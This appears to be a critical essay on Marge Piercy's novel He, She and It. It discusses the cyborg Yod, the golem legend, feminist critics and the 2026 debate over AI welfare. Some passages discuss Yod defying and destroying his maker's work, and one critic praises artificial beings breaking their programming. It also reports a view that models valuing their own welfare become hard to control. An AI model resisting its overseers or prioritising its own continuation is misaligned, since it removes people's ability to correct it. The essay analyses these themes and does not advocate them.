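Before his death, in a conversation that Wolf quotes, Yod says that "a weapon that's conscious is a contradiction" because it develops attachments, ethics and desires. He judges himself for killing. In his last message to Shira, he explains that he has destroyed the laboratory so that there will be no more weapons like him. He believes a weapon should not be able to suffer for what it does. Human soldiers can at least sometimes refuse to obey, but he could not.

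Malkah reaches a similar conclusion, which settles the doubts she had in chapter 3. College of Charleston's *10/4 Yod* quotes her as saying that "Yod was a mistake" and that it is a disaster to make a conscious being "as any kind of tool", existing only to serve its makers' needs.

Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A defender who can tell enemies from friends and live safely among the people he protects needs intelligence and feelings.
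2. Someone with intelligence and feelings will form attachments, want things for himself and judge his own actions.
3. A weapon has to kill when its owners require it, and they may use it up or dispose of it.
4. It is wrong to treat someone who has attachments, desires and a conscience in this way without his consent.
5. Nobody can consent to the purpose for which others make him, and these makers allow no refusal afterwards.
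6. Therefore, people who make such a defender to use as a weapon wrong him.

Yod's argument covers only conscious weapons, while Malkah's covers conscious tools of every kind, including a nurse or housekeeper who never has to hurt anyone. She therefore needs the stronger premise that it is wrong to make someone solely for one's own use, even if the work is harmless. Yod's experience supports the narrower claim more directly, because killing is what torments him.

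Shira raises an objection to both versions. She tells Yod that all adults have purposes and functions in a society, and describes her own programming as "scientific and nurturing". Parents and communities shape children for roles the children did not choose, and most people don't consider this a crime. Wolf replies that Shira can fail in her functions without losing her life, whereas Avram can declare Yod defective or obsolete. Malkah makes a related point with the word "only". A town may hope that its children will defend it, provided it also accepts that they have lives apart from its defence.

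### Real danger, and a gift that cut both ways

The argument largely leaves out the people who needed protecting. Loew's fear of a massacre was reasonable, and without Joseph the mob that broke through the gates would probably have killed many more than it did. Tikva is also weak. In chapter 4, two young people with dart guns guard its gate, and free towns are not supposed to be able to buy laser weapons. Yod saves Malkah's life, helps bring Shira's son home and kills several of the town's most powerful enemies. Anyone who thinks his makers should have refused to build him has to say what they should have done instead, and neither Yod's message nor Malkah's verdict is a full answer.

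Avram was partly responsible for the danger to Tikva, because Yod was the town's best defence but also a reason to attack it. The multis already threatened Tikva when Avram began, but Y-S took Shira's son to get at the cyborg and finally demanded Yod himself. Joseph's story has no equivalent, since Thaddeus hated the Jews of Prague before the golem existed and did not need him as a motive.

The danger justifies some decisions better than others. It gives Loew a serious reason to make Joseph and to send him to the gates. It gives Avram a reason to want a capable defender, and perhaps to ask Yod to risk his life, though he would have to accept a refusal if Yod gave one. It does much less to justify the self-destruct device, and it cannot justify treating Yod as the first of a series.

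Malkah's contribution is the hardest to judge. She gave Yod a need for other people, and Avram's violent models had shown how dangerous a strong cyborg could be without it. Gimel, who has no inner life, is harmless but could not defend a town. Yod is the only one of the ten who can live among people and protect them. He is also the only one known to condemn himself for killing, and he can do so because of the feelings that made him safe. Malkah could not have prevented this suffering by leaving those feelings out, since a Yod who did not care about the people around him would have been another risk to them.

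This supports the first two premises, at least for the technology Avram and Malkah had. It also means Malkah's responsibility differs from Avram's. She made Yod a better neighbour and gave him a life worth wanting, but this also made the way others used him worse for him. Since Avram was going to build Yod anyway, she was right to give him feelings. That doesn't settle whether she should have joined the project at all, and she eventually decides that she should not have.

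### Nili and the surviving notes

Malkah's alternative is Nili, a fighter from a hidden community of survivors in what used to be Israel. Nili is human, but she has so many implants, sensors and other modifications that people who meet her wonder whether she is a machine. College of Charleston's *He, She, It 9/29* notes that the characters argue about whether she or Yod is more human. The line between human and machine is blurred for ordinary people too. In a speech that McCarn quotes, Shira tells Yod, "We're all unnatural now," and lists her retinal implants, the socket in her skull and Malkah's regrown teeth.

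Malkah tells Nili that Nili's path is the right one, because it is better to make people partly into machines than to make machines that feel and still control them like appliances. Nili can do much of what Yod does, and she has a home, a people and a cause of her own. Malkah acts on this preference at the end of the novel. Her eyesight is failing beyond repair, and she leaves with Nili for the hidden community, hoping its technology can help her.

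But enhancing humans doesn't solve the problem by itself. The security guards at Y-S, called apes, are people whom the multi has altered with drugs, surgery and implants to give them inhuman strength and speed (chapter 2). They begin as humans, like Nili, but Y-S uses them much as Avram meant to use Yod. Nili is a better alternative because she can refuse, and a community could take that freedom away from an enhanced human or grant it to a cyborg.

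Yod's plan to prevent a successor does not quite work, because copies of the notes survive and Shira finds them. She misses him and at first intends to build him again. She does not want a weapon, so the argument in Yod's last message would not strictly apply to a new cyborg built without the violence. Malkah's argument would still apply, because Shira would be making a conscious being to fill her own need for Yod, and he would arrive with a lover already chosen for him. He might also turn out to be someone else, as Yod was not simply a better Gimel. Shira finally respects Yod's request and destroys the notes.

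## What Piercy and her readers have said since 1991

Critics first discussed *He, She and It* as a feminist novel about the future. It won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction, in 1993. Booker's *Woman on the Edge of a Genre* (1994) compared the novel with Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, by then a classic, and took the change between them as a sign of how feminist writers had come to mix utopian and dystopian moods. Critics soon wrote about the golem too. A special issue of the *Journal of the Fantastic in the Arts* on Rabbi Loew and his golem included an article on Piercy's novel, Sautter's *Erotic and Existential Paradoxes of the Golem* (1996). Several later critics have compared Piercy's artificial men with the cyborg that the American feminist theorist Donna Haraway described in 1985.

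### A cyborg with an ancestor

The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* says that Haraway's essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" is as close to holy writ as feminist theory gets. Haraway called her cyborg an "ironic political myth". She thought the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and physical and non-physical things were breaking down. A cyborg is a mixture from the start, so it has no lost purity to recover. Haraway liked this because she distrusted stories about losing innocence and longing to return to it. In her view, such stories impose a single identity and destiny on everyone and give women less of a self than men. Her cyborg "would not recognize the Garden of Eden", and it "is not made of mud and cannot dream of returning to dust".

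The golem is almost exactly the reverse of Haraway's cyborg, and Kluchin built her essay on that contrast. She wrote it as an undergraduate for a biologist who had studied under Haraway. She concedes that the golem legend seems to contain everything Haraway defines her cyborg against, since it runs in a straight line from dust to life to dust, inside a closed religious community led by men. But she thinks feminists should reuse such stories rather than discard them, because a man made of dust already blurs the line between natural and artificial, and no one can say exactly what happens between the dust and the man. She also objects that Haraway defines the cyborg largely by its opposition to the old myths, which leaves it dependent on them.

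In a 1997 book, Haraway chose Nili, the enhanced human fighter in Piercy's novel, rather than Yod as her example of a cyborg. She quoted a speech in which Nili calls the Jews "people of the book" who have always considered getting knowledge part of being human. Kluchin thinks Haraway paid too little attention to the religion in this. Nili's people survived a nuclear blast and mean to rebuild Jerusalem, so Haraway's example of a cyborg is loyal to a very old story about where her people came from.

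Yod would have served Kluchin's argument even better than Nili, because he feels the lack of an ancestor and Malkah gives him Joseph. Yod has no origin story and wants one, whereas Haraway expected a cyborg to find freedom in not having one. Her distrust of such stories is still partly justified, because the one Yod receives ends with the maker taking back the life he gave. Yod accepts Joseph as a forebear and then tries to prevent anyone from repeating the pattern after him. This is closer to Kluchin's reuse of old stories than to Haraway's refusal of them.

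### Makers who keep their distance

In the introduction to the 2013 thesis, Wolf discusses a Hebrew proverb that Israelis still use: the golem rises up against its maker. Wolf points out that golems revolt only in stories from the early modern period onwards, so the revolt isn't inevitable, and asks what prevents it. Wolf suspects that the makers bring the violence on themselves. They want a golem's strength, intelligence and stamina but refuse any mutual relationship with it, because they are afraid of finding out how much they resemble it.

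Wolf's thesis discusses Piercy's novel alongside Ozick's *Puttermesser and Xanthippe* and Sarah Blau's Hebrew novel *The Book of Creation*, and quotes Malkah's hope that people who can "love a date palm or a puppy or a cyborg" may learn to love each other better. By love, Wolf means a willingness to let the other person unsettle you, not romance in particular. Wolf thinks parents and children need it as much as makers and golems do.

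Yod's conduct fits this theory well. Avram keeps him at a distance and dies, while Malkah and Shira grow close to him and he spares them. Joseph's fits it less well, because Loew doesn't treat him as an equal either, yet Joseph never attacks him. The only violence between them is Loew's. Wolf wants to prevent golem and maker from killing each other, so love would also have to protect the golem from the maker. It doesn't in Tikva, where nobody who loves Yod overrules Avram.

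### Yod as a figure of liberation

Battegay gives a more hopeful account of Yod in *The Secret of the Cyborgs*, published in the catalogue of a golem exhibition that opened at the Jewish Museum Berlin in 2016. He argues that golems and cyborgs are ambivalent figures because both develop an intelligence of their own and can defy their programming, and he finds a promise of freedom in this. In his reading, Yod recognises that his own liberation and the rescue of the Jews both depend on rewriting codes. By breaking free of his creator and finally opposing him, Yod shows the other characters that they can change what they had thought was fixed. Battegay contrasts the novel with Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015), which he considers a negative treatment of the same idea.

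Battegay leaves out Yod's death, and that death makes his reading much harder to defend. Yod does oppose Avram, but with an explosion timed for the moment he himself dies on Avram's orders, and he never lives a day free of his maker. The artificial woman in *Ex Machina* walks out of the house alive, so the cyborg in Battegay's positive example fares worse than the one in his negative example. Battegay's claim about the other characters is better supported. Shira does learn from Yod, and she acts on it when she destroys the surviving notes. But she learns that nobody should make another cyborg, which would be an odd conclusion to draw from a successful liberation.

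Gelbin places Yod in a long struggle over what golems stand for. In the early nineteenth century, German Romantic writers used golems as images of a supposed Jewish nature. Achim von Arnim, whose dining club barred Jews and even converts from Judaism, published a novella in 1812 in which a rabbi makes a female golem as greedy and deceitful as he is. Gelbin links the silent golem of this period to later antisemitic ideas, such as Richard Wagner's claim in 1850 that Jews' speech was deformed and that they could therefore only imitate German culture. Jewish writers and artists have kept trying to reclaim the golem, and Gelbin counts Piercy among them. Because the silent golem has this history, it matters that Joseph and Yod talk so much and so well.

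Gelbin bases her hopeful reading on Yod's relationship with Shira, which turns him from a perfect fighting machine into a perfect lover and a surrogate father to Shira's son. She thinks Piercy, following Haraway, uses Yod to imagine a world beyond the old divisions of gender, race and sexuality. Yod does cross some lines, but gender is a doubtful example, because his makers designed him as a man and he thinks of himself as one. Templeton, however, writing in Reactor, considers him more than either a person or a male.

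The division between makers and the people they make also remains. Yod can be a lover, a stepfather and a member of the minyan, and Avram can still destroy him by using him as a bomb. Gelbin's reading fits the ending better when she groups Yod with the replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*. These characters often seem more human than the humans around them. She traces the dystopian side of their stories partly to people's refusal to show their creations empathy and treat them as equals. She compares this with the universal rights that Immanuel Kant envisaged in 1795, which people have not yet fully extended even to one another.

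Piercy does not let Shira build another Yod, which suggests that she did not mean him as a model for the future. She gives that role to Nili, who also mixes human and machine but chooses her own fights and is alive at the end. The hopes that Battegay and Gelbin place in Yod therefore suit Nili better, and Haraway's choice of Nili in 1997 fits the ending better than either of their readings.

### Piercy's own questions

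Piercy has been modest about what her fiction can do. In *Providing a Haven*, an *Artful Dodge* interview recorded in 2016, she said she writes speculative fiction to take on large social issues by changing one or more variables and seeing what happens. When the interviewer suggested that novels such as *He, She and It* might have had more social impact than her poetry, she replied, "No, absolutely not." She had already told him that poems don't change things and that political work is what gives people some ability to do so.

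The following year, the Jewish Women's Archive chose the novel for its book club and asked her how it had held up. She believed that nearly all its predictions were unfortunately coming true. The climate was changing even faster than the best science of the time had expected, and multinational corporations had grown immensely in power. (Waskow had likewise found the novel more prescient with time, in a later note to his review on The Shalom Center's website.)

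She was less definite about AI, which she thought could be both useful and dangerous. As with all science, she said, its use depends on "who gets to control it, who funds it, what it's used for". She suspected it would be used increasingly in "our endless wars". The emphasis on money and control is typical of her. She helped found the North American Congress on Latin America, a research and activist group, and spent a couple of years there studying power structures, work she drew on for the multis.

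Piercy also expected machines to approach consciousness "faster than we imagine", which led her to ask whether shooting down a machine with advanced AI would be murder, whether such an AI would be a slave and, if so, whether people should free it. She left these questions open. Governments were raising similar questions at the time, though not very seriously. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. That October, days before the interview appeared, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, dismisses these gestures as publicity stunts and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. Yod's application for citizenship, which Piercy wrote more than twenty-five years earlier, is much more serious.

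The novel complicates her remark about control. Yod's makers belong to a self-governing free town, and they want to protect their neighbours rather than make money. If good owners were enough, Yod should have been safe. Avram worked in secret and kept the decisions to himself, so one could argue that the town never really controlled the project. But the townspeople knew about Yod by the end and did not save him. In a short note on the novel, the writer Mandy Brown looks beyond the question of who is in charge and describes the book as playing with what it means to make a life, whether anyone can control it, and whether anyone ought to try.

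Piercy's question about murder also requires a distinction between enemies and allies. Killing an enemy soldier in battle is not normally murder, so a soldier might be entitled to destroy even a conscious machine that was attacking him. Joseph and Yod are a harder case, because they fought for the people who ended their lives or sent them to die.

When Piercy asks whether people should free such an AI, she assumes that someone will build one. Malkah's verdict in the novel, that making Yod was a mistake, is about the earlier decision whether to build a conscious machine at all. It offers little help to people who already have one, and Piercy's questions in 2017 are mostly about that situation.

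### The trouble with lessons from golems

Other writers have looked to golem stories for practical advice about technology, with mixed results. In the working paper *Cooking the Books*, Redfield (2011) found that Jewish bioethicists largely agree about what the golem means, rely on a narrow range of sources, and read them in similar ways. These bioethicists treat one modern Eastern European legend as representative of a tradition that spans millennia.

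His opening example is a talk that the bioethicist Paul Wolpe gave to an American presidential commission in 2010 about synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms. Wolpe used Loew's golem to suggest that Judaism looks kindly on the creation of life. He compared the letters on the golem's forehead to a genetic code and the removal of the first letter to a safety valve, and he stressed that only the most righteous people could make a golem. Redfield replies that the real Loew never mentioned a golem. The Loew of the legend is righteous because the storytellers and their audience in the ghetto wanted him to be, so his righteousness can't show that anyone has a right to create life. (Redfield himself has Rosenberg's golem malfunction, which is closer to other versions and shows how easily they run together.)

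Charles Rubin, a political scientist, made a related case in his 2013 essay in The New Atlantis. He criticized *Golems Among Us* (2004), in which Rabbi Byron Sherwin drew on the golem to support genetic engineering and stem cell research, within limits, and to argue that corporations should lose their status as persons. Sherwin relied on a Talmudic phrase about human beings as God's partners in creation. Rubin found that the phrase, which has no obvious bearing on technology, concerns a judge who gives a perfectly true verdict, whom scripture regards "as if" he had become God's partner.

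Rubin thinks the older golem stories support the opposite view. Their golems had almost no practical use and were imperfect, usually unable to speak, and making one took exceptional piety and learning. He concludes that knowledge need not be useful to be worth having, and that even the best people can make only imperfect things. Sherwin's wisdom of "knowing when to stop" seems too easy to him by comparison, because it calls for the right attitude rather than the lifetime of discipline required by tradition.

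One of Sherwin's arguments depends heavily on which golem he chose. Drawing on eighteenth-century rulings about golems, he reasoned that an embryo, like a golem, lacks the protections of a person, so people may create and destroy embryos for a good enough purpose. If he had started from Joseph, who begs for his life, he could not have assumed so easily that a golem lacks those protections.

Piercy avoids the worst of these mistakes. Malkah tells Yod at the start that most scholars doubt the legend, and that the earlier golems were mainly a mystical exercise. Piercy also doesn't treat Loew's holiness as justification for what he does. He prays and fasts before he makes Joseph, which should satisfy Rubin's demand for discipline, but he still lures Joseph to the attic. For Joseph, what Wolpe called a safety valve is death. The novel isn't evidence of what Judaism teaches about artificial life,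 but Piercy's argument doesn't need it to be. She changed one thing in Rosenberg's story by letting the golem object, and her argument depends on whether Loew can answer him.

### The dispute in late 2026

Companies now face some of Piercy's questions when they set policy. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported that month in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases, so it does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants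 to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Avram might have agreed, although his early cyborgs, made without Malkah's help, were violent and hard to control. The law has changed less. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and for now none should, partly because companies could then shift the blame for harm onto a machine that owns nothing. He finds the comparison with slavery powerful but dangerous, since it can trivialise the struggles of enslaved people and blur the difference between feeling and the simulation of feeling. Anthropic's ban does not settle Piercy's questions about whether a conscious AI would be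 a slave and whether its owners should free it.
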